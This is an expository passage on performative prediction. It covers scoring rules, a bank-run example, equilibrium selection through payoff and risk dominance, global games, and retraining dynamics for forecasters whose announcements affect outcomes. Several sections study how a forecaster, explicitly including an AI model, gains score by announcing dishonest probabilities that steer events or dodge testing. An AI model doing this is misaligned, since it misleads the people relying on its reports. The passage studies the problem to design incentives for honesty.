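Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found the same pull towards extremes in a simpler model, where the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the event would have a 60% chance without a forecast, and the true probability moves a quarter of the way towards whatever is announced. Chan's formula for the quadratic rule then gives 65% as the best forecast, although the true chance after that announcement is only 61.25%. If the chance without a forecast is below 50%, the best forecast is too low instead. But in Chan's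 second model, where the public's reaction to confident forecasts pushes the probability back towards 50%, forecasters understate the chance of the likelier outcome.

A forecaster can also steer towards predictable events without ever being caught in an error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from earlier work on decision-making. A decision-maker asks how likely each of two options is to succeed and takes the likelier one. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster tells the truth, the decision-maker takes the better option, and the expected Brier score (minus the squared error) is −0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, so the false claim is never tested and the expected score improves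 to about −0.19.

### How common and how large is the error?

Oesterheld and colleagues show that dishonesty, as in the bank example, is the normal result. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 maximises the score.

The nudge from 0.9 to 0.91 shows why. At a fixed point, a small change in the forecast alters the expected score at the rate f′(p) × g(p), where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The accuracy loss is negligible for small errors, so it doesn't affect this rate. Honesty is optimal only if the product is zero, which requires either that the public not react to small changes in the forecast at that point or that the forecaster have no stake in the outcome there. Either would be a coincidence. Under the quadratic rule, the products at the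 bank's fixed points are −0.64, 0.49 and 1.024, so the forecaster gains by forecasting slightly below the fixed point at 0.1 and slightly above the other two.

To find out how large the errors might be with more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random worlds in which the true probabilities were a linear function of the announced ones, and searched each for the forecast with the highest quadratic score. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, which left 948. The distance between the announced and true probabilities averaged 0.100, and the middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. For scale, a forecaster who overstates one outcome by 7 percentage points and understates another by 7 is off by 0.099.

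The errors tended to be larger when the self-consistent forecast was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances (a correlation of 0.41). The correlation with how strongly the forecast influenced the event was weaker (0.31). This fits the stakes explanation, because under the quadratic rule the forecaster's score depends more on the outcome when the forecast is lopsided. Real audiences may not respond like random linear functions, though. Also, apart from degenerate cases, each simulated world has only one self-consistent forecast, so the simulation measures how far a forecaster strays from honesty but can't show which of several honest forecasts it would move towards.

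For yes-or-no events, a designer can make the error as small as desired. When the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p),

so the designer needs a rule whose slope g is small compared with the rate g′ at which it changes. Under the exponential rule, g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K everywhere. The slope of the bank's reaction function never exceeds 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error below one percentage point. The forecaster then announces about 0.913, and the true chance of a run is about 0.908. Under the mirrored rule it announces 0.095 and the true chance is 0.098. The designer has bought near-honesty, but has also decided whether the bank probably survives.

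The drawback is that the payments are extremely uneven. With K = 125, the rule penalizes the same small exaggeration e^100 (roughly 10^43) times as heavily at 0.9 as at 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI model trained this way might become much worse at forecasting wherever the stakes are tiny. They also prove that, for every rule with such a tight guarantee, the ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

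With three or more outcomes, for any given limit on how strongly the truth responds to the forecast, some error remains that no proper scoring rule can rule out, however absurd its payments. When the influence is weak, this error shrinks only in proportion to it. This happens because forecasts over three outcomes can move in two dimensions. A forecaster can shift its announcement along a contour of G, where the expected score of an honest forecast stays constant, while the public's reaction moves the truth towards higher scores. Every strictly convex G has a stretch of contour that bends only gently, and there the forecaster loses less score from the error in its announcement than it gains from the change in the truth.

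Payoff dominance therefore fits neither kind of forecaster very well. A consequence-blind forecaster treats the true probability as given, so it never compares the honest scores of different equilibria. A consequence-aware forecaster does compare them, but it also considers dishonest forecasts and usually prefers one. The criterion would fit a forecaster who had to announce a self-consistent forecast, could choose which, and wanted the highest score. Even then, the scoring rule would determine which forecast it chose.

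### Grading by accuracy loss

The three honest forecasts do tie if the forecaster is graded by accuracy loss instead of by score. If the true probability is q, the forecaster's payoff becomes S(p, q) − G(q). This is exactly zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so payoff dominance selects none of them.

Subtracting G(q) doesn't change which forecast is best for a consequence-blind forecaster, because the forecaster takes q as given, so G(q) is the same constant for every option. Similarly, we can adjust the second player's payoff by subtracting G(f(p)), which that player doesn't control.

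Game theorists call two games strategically equivalent if, as here, each player's payoffs differ between them by an amount that depends only on what the others do. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) credits Morris and Ui with the general result that such games have the same best replies and the same Nash equilibria. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) shows that every game is strategically equivalent to one in which all players get a payoff of zero at every pure equilibrium.

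In the stag hunt, too, if each hunter gets 2 extra whenever the partner hunts hare, payoff dominance switches to hare although neither hunter's best replies have changed. Hunting stag together still gives each hunter 4, but hunting hare together now gives each 5 instead of 3. Defenders of payoff dominance can fairly reply that adding the 2 isn't legitimate, because a hunter who gets 5 is in a different situation from one who gets 3. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) objects on similar grounds to treating games with the same best replies as interchangeable in economics, since the players' payoffs can differ greatly.

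That reply seems right for hunters but weaker for forecasters. A human forecaster whose contract pays the quadratic score earns more at 0.1 than at 0.6. But whoever wrote the contract wanted accurate forecasts, and a contract based on accuracy loss would have served the same purpose. If the forecaster cares only about accuracy, the version in which all three forecasts tie describes its aims better than any version in which one forecast scores best.

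The switch changes a consequence-aware forecaster's behaviour because its forecast affects the true probability. G(f(p)) is therefore no longer a constant, and subtracting it removes the reward for making the event predictable. In the bank example, a forecast of 1 now scores −0.006, while each of the three honest forecasts scores zero. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if a correct forecast exists and the underlying rule is strictly proper, only correct forecasts minimise the accuracy loss. The forecaster therefore reports honestly but is indifferent among the honest forecasts.

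The grader has to know f(p), the true probability after the announcement, but the newspaper sees only whether a run happened. A payment based on that outcome alone can't reproduce this grading, because its expected value for a given forecast is a straight line in the true probability. A straight line that reaches its maximum of zero strictly between 0 and 1 must be zero everywhere, so the forecaster would be paid nothing whether or not a run happened.

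Chan proposes a fixed salary combined with audits, in which the expected penalty grows with the distance between the forecast and the true probability, p. Chan concedes that this assumption "implicitly encodes knowledge of p", and Boeken and colleagues remark that a grader who already had the true distribution wouldn't need a forecaster. Chan's audit also uses the probability before the forecast has influenced it, but it would have to use the probability afterwards to treat the bank's three honest forecasts alike.

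They also show that the grader can manage with less. An estimate of the accuracy loss is good enough if it is right on average, and two outcomes under the same forecast are sufficient to produce one. For the Brier score with n outcomes, the estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1),

where p is the forecast and r is the share of cases in which the event happened. Suppose two banks have the same reaction function, their runs are independent, and the newspaper announces 0.9 for both. If both suffer runs, the estimated loss is 0.01. If only one does, it is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, and if neither does, it is 0.81. When the true chance is 0.9, these results have probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the average is 0.0081 − 0.0162 + 0.0081 = 0, as it should be.

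So the grader doesn't need to know all of f, or even its value at the announced forecast, but does need at least two cases that respond to the forecast in the same way. A single bank on a single day supplies only one. The incentive is also weak when there are few cases. If the newspaper announces 1 for both banks, the estimated loss is 1 if neither bank suffers a run and zero otherwise. When the true chance of a run is 94.6%, both banks escape one only about three times in a thousand.

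## Does risk dominance carry over when there is no second player?

Risk dominance is a criterion for players who don't know what the others will do. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a bet to illustrate the problem. You win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But many people would hesitate, because accepting only pays on average if you are more than 90% sure the other person will accept. Refusing is risk dominant because wrongly accepting loses you $90,000, while wrongly refusing forgoes only $10,000.

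### An experiment with people

People respond to this kind of doubt. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty* (1990), Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had students in groups of 14 to 16 each choose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, because a student who deviates alone loses 10 cents for each step up or down.

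Seven groups, totaling 107 students, played ten rounds. In the first round 33 students chose 7 and only two chose 1. But a single cautious student could lower everyone's earnings, and within a few rounds the lowest number was 1 in every group. In the last round 77 of the 107 chose 1. When students played in fixed pairs instead, most pairs settled on 7.

Risk dominance fits this pattern quite well. If the only choices are 1 and 7, choosing 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, while choosing 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else also chooses 7 and 10 cents otherwise. With one partner who is equally likely to choose either number, both choices earn 70 cents on average, so neither is risk dominant. With 14 others who each choose 7 half the time, the chance that all of them do is 1 in 16,384, so choosing 7 earns barely more than 10 cents on average.

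*An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the students' behaviour to uncertainty about one another, and notes that traditional refinements of equilibrium do not explain it. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997), a later comparison of selection theories, describes the subjects as uncertain only about each other's choices. By contrast, the newspaper with the bank forecast may be unsure about the bank and about its readers, but there is no second forecaster whose choice it has to guess.

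### When only two forecasts are allowed

The oracle game supplies a second player on paper, so we can at least do the calculation. Take a world whose self-consistent forecasts include 0.5 and 0.9, and let both players choose only between these two numbers. Under the logarithmic rule the payoffs are:

| First player's payoff, second player's payoff | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | −0.693, −0.693 | −0.693, −1.204 |
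| p = 0.9 | −1.204, −0.693 | −0.325, −0.325 |

This is a stag hunt. A forecast of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.693 whatever happens, so it corresponds to hunting hare. A forecast of 0.9 scores higher if the other player matches it and much lower otherwise.

A player who leaves the equilibrium at 0.5 while the other stays loses 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. At the 0.9 equilibrium, the same mistake loses 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. The product of the two players' losses is 0.261 at 0.5 and 0.135 at 0.9, so 0.5 is risk dominant, although 0.9 has the higher honest score. Announcing 0.9 gives a player the better expected score only if they are more than 58% sure that the other will announce 0.9 too.

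Under the quadratic rule, the conflict disappears. The accuracy loss is the same in both directions, here 0.32, so risk dominance cannot rank any pair of fixed points in any world.

Risk dominance, unlike payoff dominance, is unaffected by a bonus paid after a run. A bonus of 0.1 was enough to make 0.9 the highest-scoring honest forecast for the bank, but it adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison a player makes, so the losses don't change. The choice of scoring rule still matters. Under the exponential rule with K = 1, a player who wrongly leaves 0.1 for 0.9 loses 1.227, and one who wrongly leaves 0.9 for 0.1 loses 0.941, so 0.1 is risk dominant. Under the mirrored rule, 0.9 is risk dominant instead. The modeller also still has to partly invent the second player's losses.

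For the bank, 0.6 risk dominates both 0.1 and 0.9 under the logarithmic rule, for the same reason that it ranked highest on degrees of ratifiability. This result is odd because 0.6 is the only one of the three forecasts that can never have the highest honest score.

### When every forecast is allowed

This depends mostly on restricting the forecaster to two forecasts. A hunter has to choose between the stag and the hare, but a forecaster can announce a number between the two forecasts, and should do so when in doubt.

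Suppose the first player in the table thinks that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Under any strictly proper rule, the best reply is the average, 0.7. Under the logarithmic rule, 0.7 scores −0.611 on average, compared with −0.693 for 0.5 and −0.765 for 0.9. Hedging is therefore better than both of the forecasts that risk dominance was supposed to choose between, so the one it selects is not safe in any useful sense.

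The usual interpretation of risk dominance therefore doesn't apply. In the stag hunt, a player who considers the two equilibria equally likely has a best reply that belongs to one of them, and risk dominance selects that equilibrium. In the oracle game, the best reply to the same belief is 0.7, which belongs to neither. Unless 0.7 is itself a fixed point, it is an inaccurate compromise between two forecasts that would each have been accurate.

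### Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure

Harsanyi and Selten's more general definition of risk dominance can still be applied. For two players with two options, it reduces to comparing products of losses. In larger games it has two stages, which van Damme and Carlsson set out for the stag hunt.

The first stage produces a prior, a provisional prediction of what each player will do. An outside observer assumes that each player assigns probability z to the others following one equilibrium and 1 − z to them following the other, and chooses a best reply to that belief. The observer doesn't know z and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, a hunter goes after the stag if he believes his partner is more than 75% likely to do the same, so the observer predicts the stag with probability 25%.

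The second stage is the *tracing procedure*, which turns this prior into an equilibrium. At first the players respond only to the prior. Then they gradually give more weight to what the other player is doing, until the prior has no weight left. In the stag hunt, if each player expects the other to hunt the stag 25% of the time, the stag has an expected payoff of 1 and the hare 3, so both players start with the hare and stay there.

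*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) describes linear tracing as a path of equilibria through mixtures of two games, one with an obvious solution and one to be solved. The path starts at the obvious solution and ends at an equilibrium of the game to be solved, which is the equilibrium the procedure selects.

The outer forecasts for the bank are 0.1 and 0.9. If a player assigns probability z to 0.1 and 1 − z to 0.9, their best reply is the average, 0.1z + 0.9(1 − z). If every z is equally likely, this average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The first player's prior for q therefore has a mean of 0.5.

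The second player needs the average of f(p) over the same range. Write u = p − 0.5. The product in the bank's formula is then

(u + 0.4)(u − 0.1)(u − 0.4) = u³ − 0.1u² − 0.16u + 0.016.

As u runs from −0.4 to 0.4, the odd powers average to zero and u² averages 0.16/3. The product therefore averages 0.016 − 0.0053 = 0.0107. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.016, so f(p) averages 0.5 − 0.016 = 0.484.

Now let t be the weight on the other player's actual choice. Each player's best reply is again an average:

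p = tq + (1 − t) × 0.5

q = tf(p) + (1 − t) × 0.484

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

p = t²f(p) + t(1 − t) × 0.484 + (1 − t) × 0.5.

The three weights add up to 1, so p has to be a weighted average of f(p), 0.484 and 0.5. The solution starts at 0.5 and moves as follows:

| Weight t on the other player's actual choice | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
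| First player's forecast p | 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.419 | 0.267 | 0.174 | 0.113 | 0.1 |

The path ends at 0.1 because it cannot cross 0.6. For any p from 0.5 up to 0.6, f(p) is at most p, and so are 0.484 and 0.5. When t is strictly between 0 and 1, the weighted average of f(p) and either number is strictly below p, so no solution exists in that range. The path must stay below 0.5, where the only fixed point is 0.1.

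The choice of strictly proper scoring rule doesn't affect this calculation, because every such rule gives the same best replies. The quadratic, logarithmic and exponential rules all lead to 0.1. The calculation no longer uses the honest scores or the losses from mistakes, which were most of what made risk dominance a criterion about risk.

The shape of f and the prior together determine the result. If the middle fixed point were 0.4 instead of 0.6, with the rest of the formula unchanged, the calculation would be a mirror image and the path would end at 0.9. If both players start from a prior of 0.8 with the original f, the path stays above 0.6 and also ends at 0.9.

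When 0.1 is compared with 0.6, the two prior means are 0.35 and 0.316, and the path ends at 0.1. When 0.6 is compared with 0.9, they are 0.75 and 0.765, and the path ends at 0.9. So the middle forecast, 0.6, loses both comparisons when all forecasts are allowed. The odd result, in which 0.6 wins both, occurs under the logarithmic rule when each player can choose only between the two candidates. With all forecasts allowed, the overall winner is 0.1, which beats each of the others.

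That result doesn't show much, because it assumes that z is uniformly distributed. Van Damme and Carlsson call the resulting selection rule somewhat ad hoc even for real players. For hunters, the prior at least represents something they might believe about one another. The newspaper has no comparable reason to start at 0.5, and if it knows f, it already knows that a forecast of 50% would be wrong.

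The analyst must also choose the path. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study a variant that adds a logarithmic term to each player's payoff, which rewards spreading probability over all the options. The players begin by choosing every option with equal probability, and the weight on their real payoffs then rises. If two players earn nothing unless their choices match, the path leads to the option with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs, provided no other option ties with it.

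Logarithmic tracing can contradict risk dominance. Suppose matching on A gives the players payoffs of 9 and 1, while matching on B gives them 4 and 3. The square roots of the payoffs add up to 4 for A and about 3.73 for B, so logarithmic tracing selects A. The product of the losses is 9 for A and 12 for B, so B is risk dominant. Dong and Zhang also show that the square-root rule can fail with three players. If two reasonable paths lead to different equilibria in a game this simple, the end of a path is weak evidence about what a forecaster ought to announce.

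### How global games derive the doubt

A better argument for risk dominance doesn't assume a prior about the other player's behaviour. In *global games*, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, which makes them unsure what the other will do. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two options, the players must follow risk dominance as the errors vanish.

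Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the argument with an investment game. Two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 otherwise, and not investing pays nothing. If both know θ and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing. A player who deviates from the first equilibrium loses θ, and one who deviates from the second loses 1 − θ, so investing is risk dominant when θ is above one half.

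Now suppose each person sees only a private estimate of θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, and has no other information about θ. Someone whose estimate is below 0 won't invest, since investing would lose money on average even if the other person were certain to invest. Each person can work this out about the other, so someone with an estimate slightly above 0 thinks it quite likely that the other person will stay out. Solving Morris and Shin's equation for the best reply shows that nobody with an estimate below 0.148 should invest.

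But then each person knows that the other won't invest below 0.148, and this rules out investing below 0.245. The next round of reasoning raises the limit to 0.314, and further rounds bring it as close to 0.5 as you like. Everyone invests above 1, and the same reasoning works downwards from there. The only strategy left is to invest when the estimate is above 0.5, which is what risk dominance recommends. Smaller errors require more rounds but leave the same strategy.

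Every step depends on one person's uncertainty about what another person has seen. Van Damme and Carlsson describe the equivalent chain for hunters, in which one hunter worries that a second may think that a third may think that some other hunter will leave. A hunter could be almost certain how many hares are in the forest and still have to take this chain seriously, because the number isn't *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

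The errors must also concern something the players have in common. In another version of the stag hunt, each hunter independently has a small chance of meeting a hare he will certainly chase. With ten hunters and a 1% chance each, the other nine all stay at their posts with probability 0.99⁹, or about 91%. Hunting the stag then remains an equilibrium as long as the payoff from abandoning it is at most 91% of the payoff from a successful hunt. Abandoning the stag is also an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't determine which one is played.

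Global games fully support risk dominance only when there are exactly two players. Van Damme and Carlsson compare the theories for larger groups. If three hunters must all cooperate and each gets 1 from a successful hunt, Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects hunting hares when a hare is worth more than 0.382. The global game selects it when a hare is worth more than one third. Comparing products of losses, as the economist Werner Güth proposed, puts the threshold at one half. So for a bank with thousands of depositors, "risk dominance" could mean several different things.

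### A lone forecaster's doubts

The newspaper can be uncertain about f. It might not know how many people will read the forecast or how easily they panic. This uncertainty doesn't start a chain of reasoning about other minds because, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, the forecaster can average over it. If the true probability depends on the forecast p and on some unknown fact X, then f(p) is the average of that probability over the possible values of X.

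Averaging can change the number of self-consistent forecasts. Suppose the newspaper thinks there is a 95% chance that readers respond as in the bank example and a 5% chance that they ignore the forecast, in which case a run has a 30% chance. The averaged reaction function is

0.95f(p) + 0.05 × 0.3.

With the added doubt, the curve has only one fixed point, at about 0.117. The two higher ones have merged and disappeared because the doubt lowers the curve, so it no longer reaches the diagonal near 0.6 or 0.9.

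This looks a little like selection, but all three fixed points return once the newspaper's doubt falls below about 4.7%, whereas in the investment game, which is a global game, errors of any size above zero leave only one strategy. Which fixed point remains also depends on what the newspaper is unsure about. If the chance of a run would be 80% with the forecast ignored, a doubt of 5% keeps all three fixed points, and a doubt of 11% leaves only one, at about 0.87.

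So doubt about f can sometimes leave the newspaper with only one self-consistent forecast, but only by changing the problem to one with a different reaction function. If that function has several fixed points, thinking more about the same doubts won't help the newspaper choose between them.

### What if the depositors play a global game?

There are many depositors, each with private information, so global games may apply to them even if they don't apply to the newspaper. Morris and Shin describe a model by Goldstein and Pauzner in which depositors have slightly different information about a bank's investments. But the newspaper's forecast is public, and public information can undo the selection of a single equilibrium.

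Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, give a simple version of the condition. Depositors can withdraw or wait, and the bank suspends payments if the share of depositors who withdraw exceeds its strength, θ. Each depositor receives a private signal of θ with normally distributed error of standard deviation σₓ. Everyone also sees a public signal with an error of standard deviation σ_z. The equilibrium is unique for every value of the public signal if and only if

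σₓ ≤ σ_z²√(2π).

For example, if the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the equilibrium is unique only if the public error has a standard deviation of at least 0.141. If the public signal is more accurate than that, there can be several equilibria. If the private errors shrink to 0.0125, the public error can be as small as 0.071. Private information therefore has to become four times as accurate to keep the equilibrium unique when public information becomes twice as accurate.

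The reason is that a public signal gives depositors information about one another as well as about the bank. Someone who reads a reliable report that the bank is weak knows that everyone else has read it. Depositors can predict one another well enough to coordinate on either outcome if they rely mostly on the report, but not if they rely mostly on their private signals. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) gives a matching condition. As both signals become more and more precise, the original set of equilibria returns if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the private variance.

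It may not be possible to keep the two kinds of information separate. Angeletos and Werning also study a market price that reflects what traders privately know. Better private information then makes the price more informative, and several equilibria are guaranteed once the private errors are small enough. A newspaper forecast built from depositors' messages and trades might have a similar effect. However, *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds that a more precise public signal can instead make the equilibrium unique, depending on the kind of signal.

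These models treat the public signal as news about the bank's strength, whereas the newspaper announces the probability of a run. A forecast of 90% may still suggest that the bank is weak. The models explain how depositors respond to a published forecast, but not which forecast the newspaper publishes.

If the depositors' game has one equilibrium after each announcement, global-game reasoning helps to determine f, but f may still have several fixed points. Morris and Shin show that public news can affect behaviour much more than its information about the state would justify, because people also use it to predict one another. In a version of their investment game where public and private information both have a standard deviation of 1, the effect at its peak is almost twice as large. If the private standard deviation is 2, it is more than four times as large. A strong response of this kind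 can make f steep enough to cross the diagonal three times, even though each announcement has only one possible result.

If the public forecast is so precise that the depositors' game has several equilibria, the same announcement of 60% could lead to different probabilities of a run, depending on which equilibrium the depositors follow. The reaction function then depends on how the depositors choose among equilibria, and the newspaper has to know this before it can work out which forecasts are self-consistent.

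## Which self-consistent forecast does a learning process settle on?

A newspaper that doesn't know the reaction function can still find a self-consistent forecast by trial and error. It publishes a number, sees how often the event then happens, and publishes a corrected number next time. Game theorists have used this kind of learning to choose among equilibria, and it doesn't require comparing their payoffs.

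One bank on one day doesn't produce a frequency. So suppose for now that the newspaper covers many separate banks and publishes one number for all of them every day, and that the readers of each forecast react according to the same f.

### Repeated retraining

In *repeated retraining*, the newspaper replaces each forecast with the frequency of runs that the forecast produced. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this amounts to announcing whatever would have scored best against the last round's true probability. Under any strictly proper rule, that is f(p). Here is what happens from two starting points:

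| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.446 | 0.410 | 0.367 | 0.263 | 0.166 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Starting at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.824 | 0.858 | 0.880 | 0.891 |

The first path ends at 0.1 and the second at 0.9. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so the distance shrinks. At 0.6 the slope is 1.225, so a forecast one point away from 0.6 is about 1.2 points away after the next round. Retraining therefore moves the forecast away from 0.6 unless it starts exactly there.

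The *basin of attraction* of 0.1 consists of every starting forecast below 0.6. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the curve of f lies below the diagonal, so each forecast is lower than the one before. The forecasts never drop below 0.1, because f(p) is above 0.1 for every p in this range. Forecasts that start below 0.1 rise to it in the same way, and all forecasts that start above 0.6 converge to 0.9.

Retraining therefore rules out 0.6, which Selten's test of small mistakes could not do. The starting forecast determines whether retraining settles on 0.1 or 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage of training an AI system this way, because the system reports honestly and doesn't pick the fixed point to serve some goal. The drawback for depositors is that they may get the 90% forecast because someone started the system at 70%.

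The starting point affects which forecast the process settles on only when there are several fixed points. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies retraining when the new forecast is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. If the linear part shrinks distances, the effect of the starting point decays geometrically. With the half-hearted public, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the forecasts of newspapers that start at 0 and 1 differ by 0.5 after one round and 0.25 after two. After ten rounds they differ by less than 0.001, and both are close to the fixed point, 0.4.

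### Small steps with the outcome held fixed

Developers usually train an AI forecaster in small steps. The system announces p, observes whether there was a run, and shifts its forecast slightly in the direction that would have raised its score for that outcome. The update treats the outcome as fixed, although the forecast helped cause it. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient* because the score's gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on the world.

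The average step follows from the general formula for a proper scoring rule, S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p). If q stays fixed while p changes, the slope of the score is

g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p) = g′(p)(q − p).

Putting in the true probability q = f(p) gives g′(p)(f(p) − p). The first factor, g′(p), is the curvature of G, which is positive for the usual strictly proper rules. The second is the error in the forecast. The average step is therefore zero at a fixed point and otherwise points from the announced probability towards the true one. (A system that also followed its effect on f(p) would have an extra term, f′(p)g(p), and would climb towards the score-maximising forecast.)

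Because the curvature is positive, the average step points down between 0.1 and 0.6 and up between 0.6 and 0.9 under all these rules. With two outcomes and small enough steps, the scoring rule therefore affects how fast the forecast moves but doesn't change the basins. That speed can vary so much that, under the exponential rule with K = 125, a learning rate suited to forecasts near 0.9 would barely move a forecast in the lower basin.

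The steps have to be small. Under the logarithmic rule, the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 101 at p = 0.99. The true chance of a run after that forecast is 94.3%, so the error is 4.7 points. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average step is 0.1 × 101 × 0.047 = 0.47, which moves the forecast from 0.99 to about 0.52, inside the basin of 0.1.

Small steps can also reach fixed points that full retraining misses. Full retraining settles near a fixed point only if the slope of f there is between -1 and 1. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small steps need only a slope below 1, so they can converge even where the slope is steeply negative. With the public that does the opposite of what it hears, full retraining from 0.2 never settles, but a forecaster that moves a fifth of the way each time goes from 0.2 to 0.32, 0.392 and 0.435, and approaches 0.5.

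With three or more outcomes, the scoring rule can change the direction of a step as well as its length. Suppose a forecaster gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475, and the true probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The quadratic rule moves the forecast straight towards the truth, so the second probability rises. The logarithmic rule raises the first probability so sharply that the second falls, although it was already too low. If there are several fixed points, this difference might move the forecast from one basin into another. Oesterheld and colleagues' guarantee for many outcomes therefore depends on the scoring rule. It applies near a fixed point if the public's response there is weaker than the ratio of G's smallest curvature to its largest, so the response must be weaker when G's curvature differs more between directions.

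### Learning from one bank

If the newspaper covers only one bank, it learns from single outcomes, so luck affects where its forecast settles. Under the quadratic rule with a learning rate of 0.01, a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.52 after a run and 0.48 after a quiet day, while the average change is only −0.001. Six runs in a row would raise the forecast to 0.609, where the average change is upward, and the chance that the first six days all bring runs is about 2.3%. The forecaster will therefore probably approach the fixed point whose basin it starts in, but this is less certain the closer it starts to 0.6.

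Early luck matters even more if the newspaper announces the share of all past days on which there was a run. After a run on the first day, it announces 100%, and the chance of a run on the second day is 94.6%. After a quiet first day, it announces 0%, and the chance is 8.1%. Each new day changes this share less than the previous day did, so the first few days largely determine whether the forecast eventually settles near 10% or 90%.

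### No regret, and no single forecast

Learning theorists often judge a procedure by its *regret*, the score it loses compared with some benchmark. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with an expert who knows the true probability that results from each announcement, but not the outcome. They score both on the outcomes that the forecaster's announcements produced. The best such expert answers every p with f(p), so the forecaster's expected regret in a round is its accuracy loss. They prove that, under mild conditions, regret per round tends to zero exactly when the average error does.

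Many patterns of forecasts have no expected regret. One example is a newspaper that announces 10% in odd weeks and 90% in even weeks, and Oesterheld and colleagues point out that forecasts may keep oscillating between fixed points. If the forecasts converge, the limit must be a fixed point, but it could be any of the three. Even a newspaper that always announces 60% has no expected regret. No regret is therefore a weaker selection criterion than retraining, which at least rules out 60%.

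Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use an easier benchmark, the best single model the learner could have used throughout on the same data. They prove that any procedure with vanishing regret against this benchmark yields a stable mixture, in which the learner picks one of its past models at random each time. The mixture is stable in the sense that no single model would do better on the data the mixture produces.

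The result holds however the public responds. In one of Farina and Perdomo's examples, which resembles the bank whose regulator steps in at 50%, an event happens exactly when the forecast is at most one half. If the forecaster retrains on only the last outcome, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on the whole record makes the forecasts approach one half, and a mixture of them is very nearly stable.

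For the bank, mixture stability rules out very little. Any mixture of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 passes. So does a newspaper that announces 20% half the time and 80% the other half, although neither forecast is self-consistent. The true chances after those announcements are 15.8% and 82.1%, and the newspaper's expected squared error is 0.141. The best single number to announce against the same outcomes would be their average, 0.49, with an error of 0.250. The mixture has a much lower error because it distinguishes the dangerous days from the calm ones. The stricter benchmark of Oesterheld and colleagues would still penalize the newspaper for being wrong by 4.2 percentage points on some days and 2.1 on others.

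### When learning fails to find a stable forecast

If the newspaper has only one probability to announce and can measure f, it can easily find a self-consistent forecast. The true probability is above the forecast when the newspaper announces 0 and below it when the newspaper announces 0.5, so a fixed point must lie in between. The newspaper can repeatedly test the midpoint of the interval and keep the half that must contain a fixed point. After ten measurements, it has located the fixed point at 0.1 to within a thousandth.

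The same method applied between 0.5 and 0.8 finds 0.6, which retraining never reaches unless it starts there. The forecast selected therefore depends on the search procedure, and someone who favors 0.6 could reasonably ask why retraining should determine the choice.

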